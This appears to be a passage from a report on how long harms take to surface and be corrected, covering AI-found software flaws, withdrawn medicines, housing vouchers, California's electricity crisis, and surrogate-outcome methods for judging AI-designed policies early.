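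OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a November run that confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that could let an ordinary user gain more control over a machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, including a draft repair for each. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports an October discovery, also by an OpenAI model, that ranks among AI's most consequential security discoveries so far.

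The most detailed account comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found 271 flaws that the company fixed in one release. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that some of the flaws AI found in Firefox were 15 or 20 years old. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Elite human researchers could in principle have found all the flaws that AI found, but there were never enough of them to read all the code.

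This is the strongest evidence so far that better inspection could remove many hidden flaws from a program before anyone uses it. Mozilla plans to have AI check each change to Firefox as developers submit it. But the record supports only limited conclusions about other kinds of output.

Software flaws are easy to confirm because an AI system can write an attack, run it and see whether the program crashes. No test of this kind exists for the long-term effects of a pension law. Mozilla had tried older models that only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be useful. Newer models test the possible flaws they find, and most of their alarms are real. According to an update from Anthropic, by May 2026 reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that an AI model rated as serious and confirmed 90.6 percent of them.

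A clean review is weak evidence that a better reviewer would find nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 examined Firefox early in 2026, and its work led to fixes for 22 flaws. A few weeks later, a stronger model found 271 more. The two searches may have differed in effort as well as skill, but the first was far from complete. Mozilla does not think it has found every flaw yet.

Discovery has also become faster than repair. Anthropic estimated in its update that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, so more fixes were on the way, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The long delay in GitHub's data came before discovery, whereas most of the remaining wait for these flaws is for a volunteer with time to write and test a repair. Meanwhile, attackers with similar AI systems can look for the same flaws.

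### Sorting the cases

| Case | Kind of problem | From first use to discovery | From discovery to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn medicines (medians) | Mostly latent flaws | 8 years | 6 years |
| DES in pregnancy | Latent flaw, with warnings ignored | About 25 years | Months |
| CFCs | Later-arising harm | 44 years | 13 years |
| Asbestos in Britain | Warnings ignored | About 20 years | 101 years |
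| Open-source security flaws | Latent flaws | About 4 years | 4.4 weeks |

Developers can fix a software flaw soon after it is discovered because they can usually do so without taking anything away from users. Harmful drugs and asbestos can't be repaired this way, so they have to be removed. Regulators then have to take a drug from patients it helps, and governments have to close asbestos factories.

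Medicines are the hardest to classify. A drug that damages the liver of one patient in 20,000 has a latent flaw from the start, but finding it may require giving the drug to 60,000 people, and a test that large is hardly different from ordinary use. Other harms depend partly on what doctors do after approval. The cholesterol drug cerivastatin destroyed muscle tissue far more often in patients who also took gemfibrozil. Cerivastatin's makers could have tested that combination, but not every combination doctors might choose.

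FFmpeg's flaw was also only partly present at the start. The code already used 65,535 carelessly in 2003, but this endangered nobody until another programmer changed the code seven years later. An inspection in 2003 could have found the weakness but not the vulnerability, which didn't exist yet. A developer who inspects a program only at release will miss flaws that later changes create.

### From human products to AI outputs

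The software record applies most directly to AI outputs, because AI systems now write much of the code that people use. GitHub found that a line of code written in 2020 was as likely to introduce a potential flaw as one written in 2016. If AI-written lines are no better, a company that writes twice as much code will also introduce twice as many flaws. AI inspectors could more than offset this increase, but Mozilla warns that if AI writes code too complicated for people to follow, flaws could multiply at least as fast as AI can find them.

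The record of medicines is probably too optimistic a guide to how policies and institutions will turn out. A drug reaches the public only after researchers have tried it on hundreds or thousands of people and compared them with others who didn't take it. Reviewers of an AI-drafted pension reform read it, run some projections and perhaps test it in one region. Their position is closer to that of the specialists who had to judge drugs before phase 3 trials, and 42 percent of the drugs those specialists favoured went on to fail.

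AI outputs can also spread much faster than these products did. CFCs took more than forty years to reach 800,000 tonnes a year, while a popular AI system can give the same advice to a hundred million people within weeks. If a harm occurs once in every million years of individual use, a product with 100,000 users will cause it about once a decade, and one with 100 million users about twice a week. Fast adoption would therefore reveal many rare harms sooner, as long as somebody collects the reports, but it puts far more people at risk before anyone can react. It would not reveal a harm like that of DES any sooner, because doctors had to wait for the daughters of women who took the drug to grow up, however many women took it.

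## Economic policies and institutions whose effects took years to appear

Governments rarely test policies in randomised trials, but in the 1990s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran one for a housing programme called Moving to Opportunity. For well over a decade, careful evaluations found no sign that the programme had raised anyone's earnings, because the children who gained most from it had not yet grown up.

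### A housing programme that looked like a failure

From 1994 to 1998, HUD enrolled 4,604 poor families with children who lived in public or subsidised housing in five large American cities, and assigned them by lottery to three groups. One group received help finding a home in a neighbourhood where less than 10 percent of people were poor, and a voucher towards private rent that they could use only in such neighbourhoods for the first year. A second group received a voucher they could use anywhere. A control group received no voucher.

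Four to seven years later, adults with the restricted voucher felt safer and had better mental health than the control group, but they earned no more. Their children's test scores had not improved, and their sons took more risks. HUD's *The Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Program Final Impacts Evaluation* describes these results as disappointing for many researchers and officials, who had expected large effects. After 10 to 15 years, the adults had lower rates of extreme obesity, diabetes and depression, but there was still no detectable effect on their work or earnings.

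*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) linked the families to tax records up to 2012. The table compares everyone HUD offered the restricted voucher, whether or not they used it, with the control group.

| Whose earnings, and when | Effect on yearly earnings | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, 2008–2012 | −$354 | −$1,573 to +$865 |
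| All children, once they were 24 or older, 2008–2012 | +$303 | −$831 to +$1,436 |
| Children under 13 at the lottery, at ages 16–21 | −$31 | −$481 to +$419 |
| The same age group, 24 or older, in 2008 only | +$1,841 | −$785 to +$4,467 |
| The same age group, 24 or older, 2008–2012 | +$1,624 | +$326 to +$2,922 |

Only 48 percent of the younger children's families used the restricted voucher, so the gain for each child who moved with it was about twice the average for all the younger children whose families were offered it. The gain was $3,477 a year, or 31 percent of the control group's average. The younger children were also more likely to go to college. Children who were 13 to 18 when the lottery was held seemed to lose slightly, perhaps because moving cut them off from their friends, though the loss could be due to chance.

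The table also shows how earlier researchers missed the gain. Averaging all the children together mixed the younger ones' gains with the older ones' apparent losses. Earnings measured before age 22 showed no gain because many of the young people were still studying or had barely started work. By 2008 the gain among the younger children was as large as it would be later, but only 552 of them were old enough to include, too few to distinguish the gain from chance.

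Chetty and colleagues looked at young children because their earlier study of more than five million families had found that children gain more the younger they are when they move. Anyone who divides a disappointing experiment into enough subgroups will eventually find one with a good result, so they also checked how often chance alone would produce a result like theirs across all the subgroups that researchers had examined. They put the probability below 1 percent.

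"The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children" estimates that using a voucher to move from public housing to a low-poverty area at age eight raises a child's lifetime earnings by about $302,000. This is an early estimate, because the children had been observed only into their mid-twenties. If the gains last, the extra income tax will cover what the vouchers cost beyond public housing.

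Other housing programmes show a similar pattern. Opportunity Insights' *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods* (2026) covers HOPE VI, which spent $17 billion replacing 262 poor housing projects with mixed-income housing. Adults who had lived in the old projects earned no more afterwards, but children who moved into the new public housing earned 16 percent more at age 30. Families were not chosen by lottery, so the researchers compared the sites with similar projects and children with their own siblings. They did not count the costs to families displaced by the rebuilding. *The Long-Run Effects of America's Largest Residential Racial Desegregation Program* also reports higher lifetime earnings among children moved out of segregated neighbourhoods by an older programme, Gautreaux.

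The early finding about adults' earnings has held up, but it was a poor basis for judging the whole policy. A legislature that relied on it in 2003 might have closed a programme that would eventually have paid for itself. Reviewers who can't see late effects will reject some good proposals as well as approve some bad ones.

### A market that worked for two years

In 1996 California had some of the highest electricity prices in the country, and its legislature passed a law to lower them through competition. The law covered three private utilities that served almost three-quarters of the state's customers. The utilities had to sell at least half of their gas- and oil-fired power plants, and they eventually sold all of them. They then had to buy the electricity they no longer produced on new wholesale markets, where prices changed every hour.

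The law also froze retail prices for up to four years. This left the utilities with about $65 to buy each megawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what an American home uses in a month. Everyone expected wholesale prices to be much lower. The western states had about 20 percent more generating capacity than they needed, and planners expected a surplus to last for years. According to *California's Electricity Crisis* (Joskow 2001), nobody suggested that wholesale prices might rise above the frozen retail price.

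The market opened in the spring of 1998. For two years wholesale prices stayed close to the $25 to $30 per megawatt-hour that planners had forecast. Joskow estimates that prices were perhaps 15 percent higher than they would have been under a better design, but hardly anyone outside the industry had reason to notice the difference.

In May 2000 prices began to rise. By the summer the utilities were paying around $120 for electricity that they had to sell for $65 or less, and in the first months of 2001 the average price was over $300. Parts of the state had rolling blackouts. The largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, three years after the market opened.

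### What experts had seen coming

Experts had identified several of the faults before the crisis. *An Empirical Analysis of the Potential for Market Power in California's Electricity* (Borenstein and Bushnell, 1998) simulated a market in which power companies could hold back supply to raise prices, and found that this could be a serious problem when demand was high. The outcome depended most on how much hydroelectric power was available and how far customers cut their use when prices rose. In 2000 the rivers ran low, and most customers had no reason to cut their use because the law had frozen their prices.

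The California electricity market's own monitors began to publish concerns within months of its opening. *Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis* (Farmer, Zimmerman and Cohen, 2001) records that in June 1999 one of the monitoring committees recommended giving the utilities more freedom to sign long-term contracts, which would have protected them from a jump in prices. The utilities had also asked for this, but the state regulator first refused and then allowed only limited contracts.

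Buying power at hourly prices and selling it at a fixed price was a latent flaw. Anyone could have calculated that a utility buying at $120 and selling at $65 would lose $55 on every megawatt-hour. The reviewers had the facts they needed, but they didn't take the possibility seriously.

Other harms arose only when supply became tight. Suppose a company owns 3,000 megawatts of power plants in a state that needs 45,000, and the price is $60 per megawatt-hour. If all the plants in the state can produce 50,000 megawatts, the company gains nothing by shutting off 600, because buyers turn to other sellers. If they can produce only 45,500, shutting off 600 creates a shortage. If the price then jumps to a legal limit of $250, the company takes in $600,000 an hour from its remaining plants instead of $180,000 from all of them. A company can do this without conspiring with others. A trial during the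 surplus would have shown little of this harm.

Joskow and a colleague attributed about a third of the wholesale price in the summer of 2000 to this sort of market power. Most of the rest came from expensive natural gas, hot weather, economic growth, a shortage of imported hydroelectric power and a nearly tenfold rise in the price of pollution permits around Los Angeles.

Firms that competed with the utilities for customers also found a new way to profit. In Joskow's example, a firm has bought power for the year at $58 per megawatt-hour and promised it to a customer at $60. When the wholesale price reaches $120, the firm can send the customer back to the utility, pay the customer $5 to make up for the higher retail price, and sell the power on the market. Its profit rises from $2 to $57, and the utility has to buy even more electricity at a loss. The law included both the freeze and the customer's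 right to switch suppliers, but nobody had a reason to use them this way until wholesale prices rose.

Joskow concludes that many analysts had predicted problems but none had predicted a disaster on this scale. Borenstein and Bushnell, for example, found a danger in their simulation but did not think it made deregulation a mistake.

### What it cost to reverse

California took over buying electricity in January 2001 and spent about $8 billion on it by May. It also signed contracts lasting up to 20 years while prices were near their peak. By July the market price had fallen far below the contract prices. Sweeney, in a study for the Hoover Institution, estimated that the contracts committed the state to pay more than $40 billion for electricity worth about $20 billion. Including its earlier purchases, the state had lost more than $25 billion. Customers' prices rose by 30 to 40 percent in June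 2001, although the reform was meant to lower them.

Experts still disagreed about the cause after the crisis ended. Farmer and colleagues blamed the design of the reform, arguing that California had never really deregulated its market. Wolak (2003), in *Lessons from the California Electricity Crisis*, put much of the blame on federal regulators for letting a solvable problem grow into a disaster. Wolak was not a neutral observer, having chaired the market's surveillance committee. A study for the Public Policy Institute of California (2003) found a broad failure with many causes, including too few power plants.

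We can't observe what would have happened in California in the summer of 2000 under the old electricity rules. Farmer and colleagues think that the utilities would have struggled even without the reform, but that prices would probably have been lower under either traditional regulation or fuller deregulation. Even a government that had seen the outcome would therefore have had to choose between several lessons.

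### Why a good model of the past can fail

Before adopting a reform, governments often simulate it with a model that economists have fitted to past data. The economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why this can go wrong. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas describes such models with an equation of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ).

Here y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, ε is chance, and θ is a set of numbers that describe how people behave. Economists estimate θ from past data. To test a new policy, they change x, hold θ fixed and calculate y. But people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change θ too.

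Suppose a country plans to exempt contractors from pension contributions. It has 10 million workers, each of whom brings in $2,000 of contributions a year, and 10 percent of them are contractors. That share has hardly moved in thirty years, so economists set it at θ = 0.10 in their model, which predicts that the exemption will cost $2 billion a year. Once the exemption is law, however, an employer saves $2,000 a year for every employee who becomes a contractor. If the share of contractors rises to 30 percent, the exemption costs $6 billion a year. The estimate of θ was correct for every year in the data, but the policy that the model was supposed to test made it wrong.

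Economists' models, fitted mostly to data from after the Second World War, implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas argued that simulating such a policy with these models could reveal nothing about its real effects, because workers and firms would change their expectations and how they set wages and prices. The models' good short-term forecasts were no evidence that they could evaluate a new policy.

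Lucas also expected people to adapt slowly in most cases. A model with the wrong θ may therefore keep forecasting well for some time after a reform. In the pension example, an official who compared the forecast with the first year's contributions might find that they matched almost perfectly, since few employers would have reorganised their staff yet.

The critique applies to models that hold behaviour fixed. Economists can instead give the people in a model goals and let them respond to the new rules. Borenstein and Bushnell did this with the power companies, and found the danger of withheld supply before the market had any history. But a modeller has to think of the possible responses first. A simulation in which companies can only raise or lower their output won't show that a retailer might hand its customers back to the utility.

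### Taxes and redistribution rules designed by AI

AI researchers have built simulations of this kind to design policies. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Zheng and colleagues created a small artificial economy in which AI workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. The workers learn to earn as much as they can for their effort under each tax, while another AI system learns to set income taxes that balance equality against total output. Its taxes balanced the two better than several alternatives, including one based on a well-known formula from economics.

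This deals with part of Lucas's objection, because the simulated workers adapted to each new tax and even learned to avoid it by alternating between periods of high and low income. But there were at most ten workers, and each run covered ten short tax periods. The workers had no option to emigrate, lobby for an exemption, hire an accountant or become contractors. An earlier version of the project also included games with paid human participants, which were simpler and just as brief.

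In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues tested an AI-designed rule for dividing money among people. Players in groups of four received unequal amounts and decided how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grew, and a rule divided it among them. An AI system learned from earlier games to design a rule that people would vote for. Its rule rewarded players for contributing a large share of what they had, however little that was, and gave almost nothing back to those who kept most of their money. Players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule for ten rounds each, and a majority preferred the AI's rule to the standard alternatives.

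The players voted after experiencing both rules, so their votes were hindsight feedback, but only about consequences that appeared within ten rounds. Nobody in the game could pass wealth on to children or spend years looking for loopholes. Both projects, now several years old, show that AI can find good rules for a small, closed game, but they give no evidence about how an AI-designed tax would work in a country after a decade.

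### Laws drafted with AI

Governments have begun to use AI for real laws, though mostly to write the text. In one of the earliest cases, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre revealed in 2023 that ChatGPT had written an ordinance the council had passed unanimously. The other councillors had not known this when they voted. The ordinance stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters.

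In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first*, that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to help draft new laws and to suggest changes to existing ones by tracking their effects. The government expected this to make lawmaking 70 percent faster.

No one has evaluated the long-run effects of any law or policy drafted by AI. The available evidence, such as the complaint about AI-drafted bills in the US Congress, is about drafting time and the number of corrections lawyers have to make, both of which can be measured within weeks. Even the Porto Alegre ordinance is only about three years old, and its subject is so narrow that its success would be weak evidence of how well an AI-drafted pension system or electricity market would work.

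The Emirates' plan to track the effects of laws could be useful, since it would connect drafting with results. Its value will depend on what the system measures and for how long. For example, a system that tracked only adults' earnings would have recommended ending Moving to Opportunity, because the program's earnings gains appeared years later, among children who had moved when young.

### Pilots, sunset clauses and staged adoption

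Governments can get some evidence before they commit a whole country to a policy by running a pilot or adopting the policy in stages. They can also add a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The clause forces someone to look at whatever evidence has come in by then, though it produces none itself.

San Diego was an unplanned example of staged adoption. Its utility was early to meet the conditions for ending the price freeze, so by the start of 2000 its customers were paying market prices while the rest of the state was not. Their bills were lower for a few months and then tripled. People responded by using less electricity, which suggested that higher prices elsewhere could have eased the shortage. Legislators also learned how angry voters would be, and they froze San Diego's prices again that September. This evidence was useful, but it came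 in the middle of the crisis, too late to serve as a warning.

Pilot programs are least likely to reveal problems that arise only in rare crises. If a hot, dry year with an electricity shortage occurs on average once in ten years, a two-year pilot has only a 19 percent chance of including one (1 − 0.9²). If California's law had contained a two-year sunset clause, legislators would have reviewed it in the spring of 2000 and found prices close to the forecast. They could still have learned of the danger from the monitors' reports, which covered how the market behaved in its few hours of high demand. A review can therefore find more by looking for signs of strain than by checking whether average results are on target.

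A pilot also can't show what happens at national scale, because too few people take part to have much effect on one another or on anyone else. Moving to Opportunity moved fewer than 5,000 families in five large cities. If the government had offered the same voucher to millions, rents in the better neighbourhoods might have risen, and some of those neighbourhoods might have changed so much that moving there no longer helped.

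Pilots can also mislead because people respond differently to a policy they expect to end. An employer has little reason to turn its staff into contractors for an exemption that lasts two years in one region. The exemption would therefore appear to cost little during the pilot, and the employer would reorganise only after the government made it permanent. A longer pilot helps only if people believe the rules will last.

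Uncertainty about a policy's rules can do harm. Between 1996 and 2000, while California was working out the rules of its new electricity market, investors held back from building power plants because they didn't know how they would recover their money. Slow permitting then delayed the plants they did propose, and the first new ones didn't open until the summer of 2001. A law that might expire every few years could discourage investment in the same way, and people might blame the resulting shortage on the policy itself.

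A pilot can also end too soon to show benefits that appear late. Miller and Verma (2026, *Creating Moves to Opportunity*) have registered a follow-up of a newer programme that helps families in the Seattle area move to neighbourhoods where children tend to do well. They will track outcomes including parents' earnings and children's school performance for up to seven years. In the earlier Moving to Opportunity programme, neither parents' earnings nor children's test scores had improved after four to seven years, although the younger children later earned much more. If the new study finds no gains either, officials will have to decide whether to keep paying for the programme while the children grow up.

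## Predicting late outcomes from early signs

After seven years, the officials in Seattle will know how the children are doing at school, and older records show how much people with similar school results went on to earn. The officials could use both to forecast the children's earnings years before most of the children start work, and base their decision on that forecast. An early measurement used in place of a late result is called a surrogate outcome. Doctors have long relied on surrogates, for example when they judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because it takes years to see who survives.

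If surrogates reliably predicted late outcomes, slow feedback would matter much less. A government could learn within a year or two much of what now takes it twenty years to learn.

### The surrogate index

The main statistical method for predicting late outcomes from early signs comes from economics. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) use two datasets to combine several early measurements into one prediction. The first comes from a new trial and records who received a programme and participants' early results, but the late outcome hasn't happened yet. The second is older and records both early results and late outcomes, but not who received the programme, which may not have existed at the time.

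Let W be 1 for people who received the programme and 0 for everyone else. S stands for the early measurements, X for what researchers knew about people beforehand, and Y for the late outcome. From the older data, researchers estimate the average late outcome of people with early results s and background x:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, in O].

This is the surrogate index. Researchers calculate it for everyone in the new trial and compare the two groups. If the trial assigned people at random, the predicted effect is

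τ = (average μ where W = 1) − (average μ where W = 0).

The prediction equals the programme's true average effect if three assumptions hold. Below, ⊥ means "is independent of", and Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes a person would have with and without the programme.

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded treatment | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) given X, in E | Among people with the same background, those who received the programme did not differ in advance from those who didn't |
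| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y given S and X, in E | Once the early results are known, knowing who received the programme does not improve the prediction of the late outcome |
| Comparability | dataset ⊥ Y given S and X | The same early results lead to the same late outcomes in both datasets |

Researchers can guarantee the first assumption by assigning the programme at random. They can't check the other two with these data, because neither dataset records both who received the programme and the long-term outcome.

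Suppose a school programme raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and pupils in the older data who scored one standard deviation higher went on to earn $5,000 more a year. With test scores as the only surrogate and a straight-line relationship between scores and earnings, the formula reduces to multiplication, so the programme should raise yearly earnings by 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,000.

If the school instead spends the money drilling pupils in the format of this test, scores rise by 0.2 standard deviations as before, but the pupils learn nothing useful and will earn no more. The prediction is still $1,000, because the calculation uses only the scores. Surrogacy fails because a drilled pupil knows less than an undrilled one with the same score and will earn $1,000 less. Comparability also fails, because nobody drilled the pupils in the older data.

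Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates, partly to limit this problem. Suppose the older data also include a second test with a different format, and each test now predicts $2,500 per standard deviation. Real teaching raises both scores by 0.2 standard deviations, so the prediction is again $1,000. Drilling raises only one score, so the prediction falls to $500, which is still $500 too high.

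The index can also miss a real benefit. Smaller classes may raise earnings partly through skills that tests don't measure, such as persistence. An index built on early test scores would likewise have predicted little or none of the younger children's gain from Moving to Opportunity.

### When an AI system aims at the surrogate

A head teacher will try a limited number of ways to raise a test score, but an AI system could draft a thousand programmes and recommend the one with the highest predicted earnings.

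Suppose each programme affects scores in two unrelated ways, through what pupils learn and through how well they get used to the test. Both effects average zero across the thousand programmes and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 0.05 for learning and 0.15 for test practice, because practice is the easier way to move a score. The programme with the best scores will raise them by about 0.51 standard deviations, which predicts an extra $2,560 a year. On average, the share of this gain that comes from learning is

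0.05² / (0.05² + 0.15²) = 0.1,

so the pupils will really earn about $256 more. Across all thousand programmes, the predictions are right on average. They are wrong for the winner because a programme mostly wins by being good test practice. An index that passed every check on ordinary programmes could therefore still fail badly once an AI system starts to optimise it.

Technology companies know this form of Goodhart's law as metric gaming. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a workshop of people who run experiments for online platforms. A company might find that users who are active seven days after a change tend to be active after sixty days too. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it raises seven-day activity without giving anyone a better reason to stay.

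Optimising a surrogate can also work. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used six months of subscribers' payments and reading habits to decide who should get a discount on the *Boston Globe*. When they later compared this policy with one based on actual long-term revenue, they found no significant difference and could rule out a large loss. They estimate that their approach earned the newspaper $4–5 million over three years. But their system could only choose which of a few offers each subscriber got. A system that writes whole policies might create an offer that raises early readership but drives people away later.

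### Tests of the method

Athey and colleagues tested their index on GAIN, a Californian programme of the late 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were eligible for its services and a randomly chosen control group of 1,040 were not. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. To see how early anyone could have predicted this, Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's late results and used 13,725 people in three other places to learn how jobs, earnings and welfare payments in the early period predicted employment over all nine years.

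| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's average effect over its first year and a half was almost twice its nine-year effect, because the early gains later faded. With data from that first year and a half, the index estimated the nine-year effect to within half a point.

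But an official in 1990 could not have known that six quarters were enough. The index gave 1.1 points after one quarter and 4.2 after three, and only the late results showed that these were too low. One of the assumptions also failed a direct test. With six quarters of data, people in Riverside later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with the same early record, and the gap was too large to be chance. This had little effect on the estimate here. Without the surrogacy assumption, however, the same data are compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have correctly predicted late results, which new job-training programmes could draw on.

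Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied the method to nine long trials in poorer countries. On average it underestimated beneficial effects by 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because the early measurements missed some of the ways in which the programmes helped. For a programme whose true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, that would be a quarter of the benefit. They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound. That would be unsafe for a programme designed to score well on the index, since such a design pushes the error towards overestimation.

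In the largest test, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days for 1,098 variants of Netflix's recommendation software. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time. Of the variants predicted to be beneficial, 79 percent were beneficial at 63 days, and the predictions identified 65 percent of all the beneficial variants. None of the variants predicted to be beneficial proved significantly harmful.

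The 95 percent figure makes these results look better than they are. About 79 percent of the variants had no significant effect at 63 days, so predicting no effect for every variant would have been right about 79 percent of the time. The outcome was also an average over all 63 days, and the index already included the first 14, or 22 percent of them. Still, the index may serve Netflix well. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the company could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53 percent more tests, which is easy when each takes two weeks instead of two months. A country can't make up for a missed pension reform in the same way.

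### When early and late effects point in opposite directions

Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that a change that helps in the short run seldom hurts in the long run. Microsoft, for example, reported in 2012 that it could not find an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

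The exceptions mostly concern quality and attempts to make more money from users. Judging by the first month's results would have led to the wrong choice on two changes at Facebook. In the first, Facebook switched off some of its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. In the second, Facebook sent only relevant notifications, and time on the site fell at first but was higher after a year.

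The experts may also underestimate how common such reversals are. Companies usually stop experiments that go badly at the start, so they rarely find out whether an early loss would have become a gain. They also run few long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues say that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time, and they conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

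People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra beats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, and regulators first approved drugs of this kind because they reduced the irregular rhythms, according to *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026). The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then compared deaths among patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, giving them either that drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). At the placebo group's death rate, about 37 fewer patients on the drugs would have died.

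Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines its main form with average causal effects (ACE). A treatment T improves the surrogate S, and improving S improves the outcome Y, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse:

ACE(T → S) > 0 and ACE(S → Y) > 0, but ACE(T → Y) < 0.

One possible cause is a harm that bypasses the surrogate, as when a drug steadies the heartbeat but damages the heart in another way. The trial's final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), states that it was still not known how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

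The paradox can also arise without any separate harm. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, describe how it could happen at a streaming service. Suppose 80 percent of subscribers will stay whatever happens, while the other 20 percent are wavering, and each extra hour of viewing a week makes a wavering subscriber five percentage points more likely to stay. A redesign leads loyal subscribers to watch an hour more a week and wavering ones an hour less. Average viewing rises by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 hours, but the share of subscribers who stay falls by 0.2 × 5 = 1 percentage point, because the redesign reduced viewing among the only subscribers whose decision to stay depends on it. A policy that raises average income but lowers the incomes of the poorest could mislead a government in the same way.

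Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, correct for some hidden differences between people, such as ability, by using indirect signs like test scores from before a training course. Their method still has to assume that the treatment has no effect that bypasses the surrogates. No calculation can reveal such an effect when nobody has observed the treatment and the late outcome together.

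According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, CAST also led doctors to make the opposite mistake. They applied its warning to patients with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had never studied. They too were assuming comparability, in this case that the harm found in the trial would also occur in these patients.

### Six months and a hundred years

The standard problem for Sigerson and colleagues' experts is to use what users do in the first seven days to predict how many people will use a service each day in six months. Six months is a long time for a website, but a constitution may not face its first serious crisis for several decades.

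To learn how early signs relate to late outcomes, researchers need old cases in which both are known. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users typically run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a few six-month experiments can show whether an index of early signs predicts later results. Using a constitution's first five years to predict how it will fare after a century would require data on constitutions from before 1926. There are few of these, no one assigned them to countries at random, and those countries had neither television nor AI when they adopted them.

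Even the platforms often have too little data. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components. An index of constitutional health with ten components, such as turnout and the independence of judges, would need at least ten comparable constitutions, and many more before anyone could trust it, so people have to rely on judgement for such outputs.

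### What experts can foresee over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters about world politics 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts about which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which would have their borders change or a region break away.

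The forecasts were scored with the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast of an event that happens scores 0.01, and a 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

| Average Brier score | Specialists in the subject | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
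| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Expertise helped in forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. When specialists thought a country would more likely than not become a nuclear power, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists. They also beat a formula that was given the frequency of such events in advance. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with each added year as they did for nuclear weapons. One plausible reason is that a nuclear programme takes years and needs facilities that specialists know how to look for, while a single war or government collapse can move a border.

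Forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk builds up. A constant 10 percent risk every five years adds up to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, over 25 years. Most forecasters who saw a real risk in the first five years raised their later estimates by less than this formula implies. People who review a law meant to last may well make the same mistake and dismiss a risk that is modest over five years but serious over the law's lifetime.

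The study is encouraging but small. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions.

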